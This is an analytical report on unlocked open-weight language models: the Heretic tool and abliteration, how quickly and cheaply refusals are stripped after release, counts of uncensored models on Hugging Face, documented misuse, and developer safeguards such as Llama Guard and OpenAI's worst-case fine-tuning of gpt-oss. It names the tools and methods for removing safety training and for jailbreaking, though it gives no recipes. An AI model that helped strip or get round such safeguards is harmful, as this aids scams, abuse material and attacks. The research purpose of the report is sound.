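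SC Media reports that some security companies found unlocked models valuable for advanced testing, while others preferred to fine-tune existing models for the job. Fine-tuning gives a company a model suited to its own tests, but it requires staff who know how to train one.

Unlocked copies of GLM-5.3 were already free, which complicates the critics' case. A skilled attacker with good hardware gained little from Abliteration.ai. The service makes more difference to people who lack the skill or the hardware, including small security teams as well as would-be criminals. Kurenkov had made a similar point about GPT-4chan. Nobody has measured how many people in each group the service helps.

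Abliteration.ai runs the model on its own servers, so it could check who its customers are and watch for abuse, but it has chosen to do little of either. It does not require standard identity checks, because it considers them a poor way to tell legitimate use from abuse. For ordinary access, it does not store customers' questions or the model's answers.

The company has a point about identity checks, since a person's name doesn't reveal what they intend to do. But a check can still discourage someone who doesn't want the police to find them, and it gives investigators somewhere to start after a crime. Not storing conversations protects a security team that is testing a client's secret weaknesses, but if a customer used the service to plan an attack, investigators might never see the model's answers.

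In July 2026, two months before the launch, the Combating Terrorism Center published *Guardrails Under Test*, which said that safeguards are "probably removable for all open-weight models". The paper called for developers to test how well a model resists abliteration before releasing it, and for legal obligations to extend to companies that run models for others. Such obligations could make a company like Abliteration.ai responsible for how it provides access to unlocked models.

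## How long does it take from release to an unlocked version?

Heretic's developer says he unlocked Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release in April 2026. Two years earlier, people waited 20 days for a good unlocked copy of the larger Llama 3 model. Over those years, altering a model became much cheaper, and Heretic automated most of the skilled work. But the two times measure different things. At least one capable model from 2025 also had no known published unlocked copy for about 20 months.

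### When to start and stop the clock

Every interval here starts on the day the weights become public, because nobody outside the company can alter a model before then. This is often the day of the announcement, as it was for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss in Commey's comparison of release dates. But when the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it let people use the model on its servers immediately and published the weights eleven days later.

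The first event to consider is a prompt jailbreak, which requires no change to the model. Kimi K3 could have been jailbroken this way before its weights were released. The jailbreak may even be older than the model. In CAISI's tests, one already in common use worked on an updated DeepSeek-R1, so there is no wait for a model like that. Mistral 7B often needed no jailbreak. The table below therefore omits the date of a model's first prompt jailbreak, which is less informative than how often well-known jailbreaks work.

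The next event is the first published unlocked variant. A researcher who unlocks a model and keeps it private has shown that it can be done, but other people still have to unlock it themselves or wait for someone to publish a version.

Most users also have to wait for a compressed copy that fits on an ordinary computer. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* argues that a model isn't available at scale to people who build applications until someone compresses it and posts the copies. Compressing a model doesn't require knowing how to remove refusals, and volunteers have partly automated it. The most productive account runs a public request page with about 3,000 discussions. So a popular model probably gets compressed copies quickly, while an obscure one may wait until somebody asks.

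Which of these dates matters depends on who wants the unlocked model. Commey's model of release decisions assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove a model's safeguards, but that those safeguards may still deter opportunists. It also distinguishes the date the weights are released from the date a particular group can use them. A state agency with its own engineers doesn't need to wait for a volunteer to upload an unlocked version, while a casual user waits longest because they need either a compressed copy or a website that sells access.

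### The known dates

The clearest date is for Llama 3, which Meta released on 18 April 2024. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a paper from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, reports that a "high-quality" unlocked version of the 70-billion-parameter model took 20 days to appear, which puts it at about 8 May. A worse version may have come out sooner. The maker of the high-quality version used abliteration, about a month before the June 2024 paper that described the finding behind the method.

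Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and by early August a user was complaining that an "uncensored" version still refused requests. The first such version therefore took at most about three weeks to appear, though it may not have worked.

The date for Gemma 4's weights comes from Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a November 2026 study of ten open-weight models.

| Model | Weights public | First documented unlocked variant | Interval | Source |
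|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 3 March 2023 (leak) | None needed: base models with no safety training | Does not apply | The torrent link posted that day |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | In use by early August 2023 | About three weeks at most | Meta; a user's complaint |
| Mistral 7B | 27 September 2023 | Not established; few refusals to remove | Not established | Mistral AI; Volkov |
| Mixtral | Not established | Not established | Not established | None |
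| Llama 3 (70B) | 18 April 2024 | About 8 May 2024 | 20 days, to a "high-quality" copy | Meta; Volkov |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | Not established | Not established | Meta |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Not established | Not established | Commey |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Not established | Not established | Google |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Not established | Not established | Alibaba |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Not established | Not established | OpenAI |
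| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | Claimed for the day of release | 90 minutes, unconfirmed | Young; The Irish Times |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Not established | Not established | Commey |

"Not established" means that the sources consulted for the table give no date. The model may still have been unlocked, and a record of it may exist elsewhere. For example, the Financial Times tested an altered Gemma 3, so at least one existed by May 2026. Perplexity's R1 1776, an altered version of DeepSeek-R1, is dated 18 February 2025, but Perplexity had removed mainly political censorship.

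Hugging Face records when each model's page appeared, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* used those dates for its monthly counts. The same dates could fill many of these gaps by showing the time between each original model and its first unlocked copy, though deletions would distort the result. For example, one account that had posted 936 compressed copies disappeared, along with its models, after the survey collected its data.

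The table can't show whether the wait is getting shorter, because it has only one reported interval, one upper limit and one claim, for models of different sizes. The Llama 3 figure also counts only a copy that worked well, and the Gemma 4 figure might be longer by that standard.

### Gemma 4 in 90 minutes

Weidmann, Heretic's author, made the claim to the Financial Times in the article that The Irish Times also ran. The newspaper doesn't report checking it.

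Young found that Google created the Hugging Face page for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on 11 March 2026, but that the page's public history began on 2 April with a change labelled "Preparing for release!" The page doesn't show what time downloads opened. Confirming the 90 minutes would require that time and the time Weidmann finished.

The speed itself is believable. The files for this version total 62.6 gigabytes, which would take under nine minutes to download at one gigabit per second. When Young ran Heretic on models of about this size, using a single high-end chip, the automated search for a good alteration took a median of 18 minutes with one group of methods and 81 minutes with another. Even the slower search leaves just enough time for the download. A smaller Gemma 4 model would be quicker, and the article doesn't specify which one Weidmann used.

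It also doesn't show how well the altered model worked, which could vary a lot. Before any change, the 31-billion-parameter model refused 89% of the 972 harmful prompts in Young's test. The four methods he used to alter it left it refusing 90%, 68%, 40% and less than 1%. Weidmann knows his own program better than anyone, so he may well have had a good result, but he had little time to test it.

He told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards within 90 minutes, but he did not say that he had published the result in that time. If he uploaded the model later, the interval to the first published variant was longer. People may have waited longer still for a version they liked. In an online discussion of a small Gemma 4 model, one user had tried two supposedly uncensored versions, and both still refused to explain how to make a pipe bomb. Another user had decided to wait for a better version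 from a maker he trusted.

The claim is good evidence that a skilled person using Heretic could alter a new model on the day it came out, but weak evidence that ordinary users had a reliable unlocked Gemma 4 that evening.

### The falling cost of computing

The computing needed to unlock a model is better documented than the time between its release and an unlocked version. Volkov estimates that removing a model's safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains and runs most language models. At 2024 cloud prices, the computing cost less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

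The figures for the three years are for different tasks. Hardly any popular open-weight model had been trained to refuse in 2022, so the estimate for that year is presumably a calculation of what the older methods would have needed rather than a record of an actual attempt. Palisade's work in 2023 included unlocking a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which took tens of hours.

The two 70-billion-parameter models offer a closer comparison. Lermen and his colleagues spent less than $200 on Llama 2 in October 2023, and Volkov spent less than $2.50 on Llama 3 nine months later. The cost fell a great deal, though the true ratio could be well above or below 80 to 1 because both amounts are upper limits.

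The saving comes partly from better methods and partly from smaller models. Volkov points out that the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 all scored about 68 on MMLU, a widely used exam-style test of knowledge. In under a year and a half, the size needed for that score had fallen by a factor of 17. Someone who only wants a model of that ability therefore has far less to download and alter, though the most capable models available are still very large.

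The dollar amounts also leave out people's time and any failed attempts. Palisade already had training examples from earlier papers, and someone starting without them would have had to find or write some. For most people in 2024, knowing what to do was a bigger obstacle than the $2.50 cost of computing, which is why Heretic could have such a large effect on the number of unlocked models.

Volkov expected costs to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025. The times that Young measured in 2026, 18 and 81 minutes, are hard to compare with Volkov's because they cover an automated search through 100 versions of each alteration, while Volkov's seem to cover only one. Without adjusting for that, Young's times don't look like a further fall, since he used a newer chip on models less than half the size of the larger Llama 3. Whether or not costs fell, the computing now costs so little that further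 savings would hardly change who can unlock a model.

### How good are the unlocked copies?

A model uploaded as "uncensored" may still refuse many requests. Young tested eight altered models that other people had published, including two made from the same Qwen model, which Alibaba had released in August 2026. One of the two refused 1.4% of his 972 harmful prompts. The other refused 26.4%, although its page listed no refusals on 100 test prompts.

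The makers of that copy weren't necessarily dishonest. Heretic counts refusals by looking for typical phrases at the start of an answer, and it chooses the best version using the same 100 prompts that produce the published score, so a model can do well on those prompts and worse on others. Young used different prompts and had another language model judge the answers, but he didn't have people check the judge's decisions, which is a weakness of his method.

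Luck also matters. Young altered two small Qwen models twice with each of five methods, changing little except the random numbers that guided the search. Between the two attempts, the share of harmful prompts the altered model refused differed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in one case by 25.2. The first person to publish an unlocked version may have had a bad run, and someone else could do much better the next day with the same program.

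A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to give a harmful answer. In Young's main tests, a second automatic judge classed only about 75% of the altered models' non-refusals as harmful. The rest could include evasive, mistaken or useless answers. Volkov gives a similar warning about his own results, since the usual success rate counts attempts to answer and a model that wrote gibberish could score well. He thought his altered models' answers looked reasonably good "to the naked eye", but hadn't yet measured their quality.

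The other common complaint, which jakkos made on Hacker News, is that unlocking makes a model less capable. Young's results are more favorable to unlocked models. He tested 42 altered models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and programming. Their average scores were between 4.2 percentage points lower and 0.9 points higher than the originals', and he treats differences of one or two points on a single test as noise. Nearly all of them also refused fewer harmless questions than before.

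Some alterations damaged the models. In an additional experiment, Young corrected one method to suit the design of certain models, and it removed more refusals from all four that he tried. But the altered Gemma 4 lost 21.4 points on average, and 53 points on one programming test. A user who asked it only about forbidden subjects might not notice the damage until it failed to write working code.

Young's results don't fit the claim that unlocking always ruins a model. Two of the public copies that refused least, made from the newest Qwen and OLMo models in the study, had average scores within one point of the originals. This doesn't prove jakkos wrong, because he may have tried worse copies or noticed faults that appear in long conversations but not in short tests. Young also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which many people now rely on for hard problems.

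Unlocking a model without reducing its abilities doesn't give it new knowledge. Young cites an experiment in which abliteration raised a model's rate of unsafe answers from 10% to 47% but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### Models that people leave alone

Very large models are harder to unlock because hobbyists generally lack the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, while the smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. Commey warns that a downloadable model is still far from usable for people without such equipment.

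A large model stays locked only until someone with enough hardware decides to unlock it. Perplexity altered the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 within weeks of its release, and Abliteration.ai was selling access to an unlocked GLM-5.3 the month after it came out. Developers often publish smaller models alongside the large one, as DeepSeek did with R1, so hobbyists can work on those.

People also don't bother to unlock models that few want to use. Young found public unlocked versions, made by other people, for nine of the ten models in his study. The exception was OLMo-2-32B, which the research institute Ai2 released in March 2025. It was unusually open to modification because Ai2 had published its training data as well as its weights.

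The original model refused 83% of the harmful prompts, and Young's most successful alteration reduced this to less than 4%, so its refusals were not what had kept it from being unlocked. Apparently nobody had bothered to try. Alibaba's Qwen models, which people often unlock, are far more popular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that one of them was the top open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking, in August 2025.

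Automation may be ending this kind of neglect. OLMo's successor, Olmo 3.1, came out in December 2025, after Heretic, and it does have a public unlocked version, made by the prolific Heretic user MuXodious. That version refused only 0.7% of Young's prompts. Someone with an automatic program can try every model, including those with few users, whereas an expert who needs several days to alter each one has to choose carefully.

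The study also meant that OLMo-2-32B was no longer an exception. Young published five altered versions so that other researchers could repeat his tests. Anyone who wants one needs a Hugging Face account and must share their contact details with him, but approval is automatic.

### Are newer models harder to unlock?

Hacker News users had disagreed about this. Weidmann, who is unusually well placed to judge, reported that ordinary abliteration still worked well on older models but was often "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones, so he added a new method to Heretic.

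Young compared older and newer releases from the same developers and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder. The result varied with the models, the method and the amount of change he allowed. He altered each of the larger models only once with each method, so some of the differences between generations could be chance. The newer models also differed in size and design, either of which might have made a method work better or worse without the developer intending it.

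His results probably make the models look more resistant than they are, because he gave every method the same limited search and other people did better without that limit. His best version of Olmo 3.1 still refused 10.8% of the harmful prompts, compared with 0.7% for MuXodious's copy. On the newest Qwen model, his best version refused 14.0% and the better public copy refused 1.4%.

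## Who makes and uses unlocked versions, and what harm has been shown?

At least 1,055 Hugging Face accounts have published altered models. One belongs to MuXodious, who made the unlocked Olmo 3.1 that refused less than Young's. Three studies have tried to count such models and find out how people use them. They show clearly that unlocked models answer most harmful requests. They also document some misuse, but none measures how much harm the models have added.

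### Three ways of counting

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 model pages from 1,303 accounts. His search terms also included "roleplay", which might describe a model that still refuses as usual, so some of the 8,608 may not be unlocked.

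A keyword search also misses models whose makers don't call them uncensored. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Zilong Lin and three colleagues looked instead at how models are related to datasets and to each other. A model trained on a collection of harmful answers, or merged from two unlocked models, probably won't refuse much, even if its page doesn't say so. They used 2,436 labelled models to train a program to recognise such relationships, then ran it on 17,104 candidates collected by July 2025. It classed 11,598 as unlocked. They tested 84 of these and judged them all unlocked.

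Lin and colleagues use "uncensored" for any model without proper safeguards, including models never trained to refuse. The most downloaded model on their list is the original Mistral 7B base model, with nearly 20 million downloads. The list also includes GPT-J, the base model behind GPT-4chan, and R1 1776, which still refuses many harmful requests. Their total therefore doesn't show how many models people have altered.

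10a Labs avoided part of this problem in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* by separating altered models from their copies. By early March 2026, people had made 8,164 compressed copies of the 3,471 altered models it identified.

| Study | Models found | Data up to | Main weakness of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 8,608, including compressed copies | September 2025 | Some search terms don't imply unlocking |
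| Lin and colleagues | 11,598, of which 8,647 are compressed copies | July 2025 | Includes models never trained to refuse |
| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | March 2026 | One language model sorted them, and nobody checked its work |

All three studies searched Hugging Face, so they would have missed models that people share privately or only on other sites. Lin and colleagues found that 3,826 of the models in their study had also spread to at least one of five other hosting platforms.

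Unlocked models still account for a small share of downloads. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads for all the models in his study, though he lacked figures for about a tenth of them. A single ordinary chat model from Alibaba's Qwen family had 38.4 million, and Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million models at the time.

### Makers and repackagers

The people who alter models and the people who compress them are mostly different. Besides accounts that had published altered models, 10a Labs counted at least 1,011 that had published compressed copies. Only 24% of the accounts that had published altered models also published compressed copies. The people who compress models take them from the alterers' public pages, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate.

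Many people make unlocked models. About 61% of makers published only one, although 22 accounts produced 31% of the originals. Repackaging is far more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The first and third of these accounts may not be independent, because the third's owner describes himself as part of the first's team.

Repackagers don't necessarily care about unlocking. The third account, run by a student in Cyprus, has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, but only 364 of its conversions appear in the survey. The second account, by contrast, picked models whose names or descriptions contained words like "uncensored".

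Repackagers can greatly extend a popular maker's reach. They have made about 1,800 compressed copies of huihui-ai's 192 original models, and these copies would remain even if huihui-ai deleted everything it had published.

It is less clear how many people use the compressed copies. Sokhansanj reports that they made up 47.5% of the pages but only 10.1% of downloads, and concludes that people mostly prefer full-size models. The 10.1% figure is hard to reconcile with his finding that one account had 21.5% of all downloads, because 10a Labs identifies that account as the largest publisher of compressed copies. He probably undercounted compressed copies, because he relied on each page's labels to identify them and treated unlabeled pages as full-size.

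Both studies found makers turning to Chinese models, which account for 38% of all entries in the 10a Labs survey. In Sokhansanj's data, Qwen's share of unlocked models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. Neither Sokhansanj nor 10a Labs asked makers why they chose Qwen. Sokhansanj suggests that they like it because it works well in many languages and has good instructions for fine-tuning, while 10a Labs attributes the choice to its popularity.

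### What people build with unlocked models

10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications that use or recommend unlocked models, and found 1,643. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Hartford's Dolphin models powered 499 of the applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, which offers Dolphin in its standard catalogue, so a developer can add it with very little work.

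The survey classed 411 of these applications, or 25%, as "explicitly malicious". GPT-5 sorted the applications, as it had the models, and nobody checked a sample, so the error rate is unknown. 10a Labs called the other 75% "ambiguous" and reported no harmless group. A program that summarises documents with an unlocked model therefore counts as ambiguous, even if its developer only wanted to avoid needless refusals.

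At least 145 of the 411 entries in the malicious group must be something other than hacking tools, because the survey found only 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators, not all of them necessarily malicious. The group's definition also covers applications for "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a good deal of fiction that is legal.

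Two security professionals reviewed GitHub applications by hand for Lin and colleagues and classed 14 of 229, or about 6%, as malicious, well below the other study's 25%. All 14 were for sexual role play or storytelling, and the reviewers considered most of the rest benign. The two studies searched for different models and used different definitions, so the 6% doesn't correct the 25%. But the gap shows that the result depends heavily on who classifies the applications and what they count as malicious.

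The existence of an application also doesn't show that anyone uses it. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's rough equivalent of likes) between them, an average of about seven each.

Lin and colleagues also looked at commercial websites. They identified the models behind 65 sites that advertised uncensored AI, and 52 of these sites used models on the researchers' list. Of those 52, 37 offered sexual role play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers had included every site listed in two directories of adult chatbots, which would have raised the role-play figure. Still, makers advertise similar purposes on Hugging Face, where they mention sexual role play for 3,446 of the listed models and offensive cybersecurity for 413.

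### Why people want them

None of the three studies asked users why they chose an unlocked model. The evidence about motives comes from what makers and sellers advertise and what a few people have said publicly.

Sexual role play appears to be the most common specific purpose. Lin and colleagues classify it as cybercrime, along with sexual storytelling, hacking and malicious code. That category is too broad, because most of the sites in their study could be serving adults who write fiction about other adults, which Hartford defended as a legitimate use. His critics have a better case when the characters are children. A model that has lost its refusals will not reliably allow the first kind of fiction and refuse the second, so the person running the site has to block sexual content about children, and may not do so.

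Other users want help with ordinary work that models refuse too often. Lin and colleagues found 807 models advertised for unrestricted programming and 390 for medical advice and anatomy. Critics can fairly reply that the remedy is a model that refuses more accurately rather than one that never refuses, but users can't make that model themselves and have to wait for a developer to do it.

Some users object only to certain refusals, such as political ones. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that these can make Chinese models less useful abroad. Perplexity's R1 1776 kept many of its non-political refusals, yet it had 2,167 likes when Lin and colleagues collected their data, second only to the original Mistral 7B. Perplexity's name recognition must have helped, but the model's popularity suggests that many people would be satisfied with less than full unlocking.

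An open-weight model run at home is private whether or not it has been unlocked, since no company sees the conversation, so privacy alone isn't much of a reason to unlock one. But someone whose questions are both sensitive and likely to be refused, such as a person with an embarrassing medical problem, has reason to want a model that is both local and unlocked. Sokhansanj adds that the original developer may require people to log in to download a model, while third parties often don't, so people who download from a third party can avoid leaving a record. He sees this as a difficulty for regulators, who can't monitor models on personal computers.

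Security researchers and the police also have uses for unlocked models. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR they can help catch criminals, and Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said law enforcement could use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. But a model that simulates attacks for a bank will also help a real attacker. Lin and colleagues found that at least one commercial security assistant, which its makers offer openly to professionals, also came up in discussions on underground forums.

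### Weidmann's argument about power

Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, has a broader reason for removing refusals. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities", meaning the big companies with closed models, decides what AI may say, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever".

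Academic researchers share part of his concern. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann found that control over what models are allowed to say is concentrated among a few AI companies and governments, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's *Digdeep Podcast* (2026). They point out that measures against misinformation and harmful content can also be used for censorship. DeepSeek-R1's answers on Taiwan are a clear example.

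Weidmann is also right that governments and large companies don't need Heretic, because they can hire engineers to alter a model or train one that doesn't refuse. Refusals in a published model therefore restrict ordinary users more than powerful ones.

This doesn't mean that everyone should have a model with no refusals. Schwartz said that people can now use such models "for great things and terrible things". *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, complaining that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent". Weidmann answers that AI is a tool, much like a search engine, and that criminals use all tools. That is true, but some tools are more useful to criminals than others, and the comparison doesn't show how useful an unlocked model is to them. Search engines also have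 restrictions, as Google's results for violent searches show.

His remedy also only partly addresses the problem. Unlocking a model removes its developer's control over refusals, but the developer still chose what the model learned and can decide not to publish the next one. Heretic's users can't modify models whose weights stay private, which are usually the most capable. Equal ability to discuss politics might help limit a government's power, but equal access to instructions for a poison or a scam does not.

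In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts provided 60.6% of the downloads of unlocked models. These accounts have a weaker kind of power than the one Weidmann objects to, because none of them can stop someone else from making a rival version.

Sokhansanj proposes a middle position, in which communities or individuals train models to follow their own values. This resembles the separate layer of values Hartford wanted, but the model underneath would not be blank. It would address Weidmann's complaint that a few companies set the rules for everyone, as long as people could agree on which refusals, if any, every community should have to keep.

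### How often unlocked models comply

The best evidence is on how the models respond to harmful requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 prompts to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models fully or partly complied 80.0% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered models. These figures come from the peer-reviewed version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, published in October 2025. The September 2025 preprint gave 74.1% and 18.8%, and 10a Labs still quotes the 74.1%.

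GPT-5 judged the answers. Sokhansanj judged 300 of them himself as a check, and his judgments on whether a model had complied matched GPT-5's 99.7% of the time. This is a much better check than 10a Labs made on its classifications, although he was the only human judge.

His average for unaltered models depends heavily on which ones he chose. One of DeepSeek's small models complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four models averaged about 14%. He also didn't test the original versions of most of the altered models, so the gap between the two averages doesn't show exactly how much the alterations changed each model.

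Some of his "unsafe" prompts, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, would break Chinese rules but would not strike many people as harmful. An American developer would not consider it a failure if its model wrote the poem. But the difference between altered and unaltered models was just as large for plainly harmful requests, such as one for a phishing script aimed at elderly people. Compliance with these rose from almost nothing in the unaltered models to more than 75% in the altered ones.

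Lin and colleagues got a similar result with different prompts and models. They put 55 harmful questions to 106 models, of which they had classed 84 as unlocked and 22 as safety-trained. The unlocked models answered 69.29% of the questions and the safety-trained models 23.12%. They also compared 12 abliterated models with the originals and found that abliteration had raised the rate from 12.51% to 68.03%.

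The researchers counted a response as an answer if it contained none of 227 typical refusal phrases, so a model that refused in unusual words or wrote nonsense would have counted as answering. So they also had two other language models rate how harmful each response was on a scale from 1 to 5. The unlocked models averaged more than 4 and the others less than 2, which suggests that most of the unlocked models' answers were not just unusual refusals or nonsense.

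Along with Young's later tests, this is strong evidence that unlocked models usually comply, but it does not show that their answers work. Both studies used language models to grade the answers, and a language model can recognise instructions for making a drug without determining whether the recipe would produce it.

### Documented misuse

Muah.AI, a website for sexual role play, is the clearest case in the three studies. It had over 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Lin and colleagues worked out from its users' discussions that two of the models it offered were renamed copies of Dolphin. 404 Media had reported on data hacked from the site, which contained prompts describing child sexual abuse. The site bans such prompts and began to remove them, but some users found ways around the ban.

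Even this case doesn't show exactly what the unlocked models contributed. Subscribers could also choose closed models, including GPT-4, and Lin and colleagues don't say which model answered the hacked prompts.

They found less on criminal forums than the title of their paper might suggest. They collected 16,106 listings from three forums known for advertising malicious AI tools, 32 of which involved models on their list. About 20 of these promoted applications such as WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals whose sellers said it used GPT-J. In the others, experienced users explained how to set up a similar tool at home. The listings show that criminals are interested in such models and try to sell access to them, but not that anyone has committed a crime using one.

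The other examples are anecdotes. NPR reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing in the United States. Alice found a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted an AI to make scam calls, and another who recommended Heretic. The report does not say whether the person in either case went further, and the person in the chat room may have been boasting.

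Researchers would probably see few cases even if misuse were common. A person who runs a model at home leaves no record with its developer. The prompts on Muah.AI became public only because somebody hacked the website, which stored conversations centrally. The small number of known cases therefore doesn't show whether misuse is rare or widespread.

### Added harm

To show that unlocked models have increased harm, a researcher would need to know what their users would have done without them. Some could have used an unaltered model. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots, with their safeguards in place, to plan mass violence and to generate sexual images of children. In CAISI's tests, a well-known prompt jailbreak usually got past the updated DeepSeek-R1's refusals. WormGPT's sellers said they used a model that had no refusals to remove.

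A prompt jailbreak takes some effort and may stop working, and a company that runs a chatbot can close the account of someone who misuses it. An unlocked model on a home computer removes these obstacles. The difference should matter most to people with little skill or patience, for tasks that a modest model can do well. A scammer who wants a hundred persuasive messages is more likely to benefit than someone trying to build a weapon, who also needs materials and expertise. This is a reasonable guess, but the three studies have no data on victims, crimes or losses that could test it.

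Sokhansanj cites an experiment in which researchers developed ransomware by combining an unlocked model with a more capable one that still had its safeguards. This suggests that a weaker unlocked model can help with the part of a job that a better model refuses. But researchers who can run such an experiment may also have been able to write that part themselves.

Hunter is more worried about encouragement than information. He described abliterated models that responded enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb, and feared the effect on someone with nobody else to talk to. Such encouragement would go beyond what a search engine offers. Unaltered chatbots may have the same problem, since some parents have accused them of encouraging their children to harm themselves. None of the three studies compared how people respond to unlocked and unaltered models, which researchers would need to do to find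 out whether the unlocked ones are worse.

Stories that describe child sexual abuse are a different case because the text itself is the harm. The altered Gemma 3 in the Financial Times investigation generated some, and the prompts on Muah.AI show that some users want them. No one yet knows how many such stories people have generated with unlocked models, or how many they would otherwise have found or written elsewhere.

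## What have developers tried in order to make safeguards last?

No developer has found a way to make refusals survive in a model that anyone can alter. Filters placed around a model protect a developer's own product, but people who download the model can run it without them. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In the most promising attempt to build a lasting safeguard into the weights, researchers left dangerous biology out of a model's training text, so that it had less to reveal if it stopped refusing. If none of these measures is enough, a developer can keep the weights private.

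### Filters around the model

On 7 December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, one of the free safety tools presented in its *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023). Llama Guard is itself a language model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that Meta fine-tuned to sort text into categories of risk. It can check a user's message before the chatbot answers and check the answer before the user sees it. Meta's technical paper, *Llama Guard* (2023), calls this kind of tool an "input-output safeguard".

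Fine-tuning or abliteration can remove a chatbot's refusals, but a separate filter keeps working because it isn't part of the chatbot. A business could even run an unlocked model behind a filter with its own rules.

Whoever runs an open-weight model also decides whether to run a safety filter with it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of these models have only two kinds of safeguard, limiting what the model knows and training it to behave differently. Both are in the weights, where users can try to undo them.

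### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove gpt-oss's refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that other developers had estimated the harm from their open-weight models by reporting how often the models refused unsafe prompts. These refusal rates describe only the model as released, so the OpenAI researchers attacked their own model before publishing it, using what they called malicious fine-tuning.

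OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist training data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they retrained the larger gpt-oss model until it almost never refused unsafe prompts, with little loss of general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and trained it further in web searching. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles. They kept all the altered versions private.

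OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the "High" level in the company's safety policy. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared an altered version of gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High.

The model altered for biology beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was good at answering written questions, but worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Training on hacking tasks made almost no difference to performance on hacking tests. When the model failed, it was usually because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too soon, not because it lacked hacking knowledge. No model, including o3, could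 complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, even after this training.

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make open-weight models in general more dangerous. It compared the altered gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528 and two other Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was usually the best at biology, but on most tests at least one of the others came close without being altered. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add at most a little to what people could do in biology with open-weight models.

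This answer depended partly on when OpenAI made the comparison. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran some of the tests, found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the testing, and OpenAI's own follow-up found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss, which made the release of gpt-oss look less significant.

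If every developer reasons this way, each can publish a model slightly better than the last, and open-weight models can gradually become very dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. The High threshold is useful because it doesn't change when a competitor releases a new model.

The comparison with the Chinese models was also uneven because OpenAI did not retrain them, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That would make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. A more serious problem for OpenAI's conclusion is that a real attacker might do better than its researchers did. They admit that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out.

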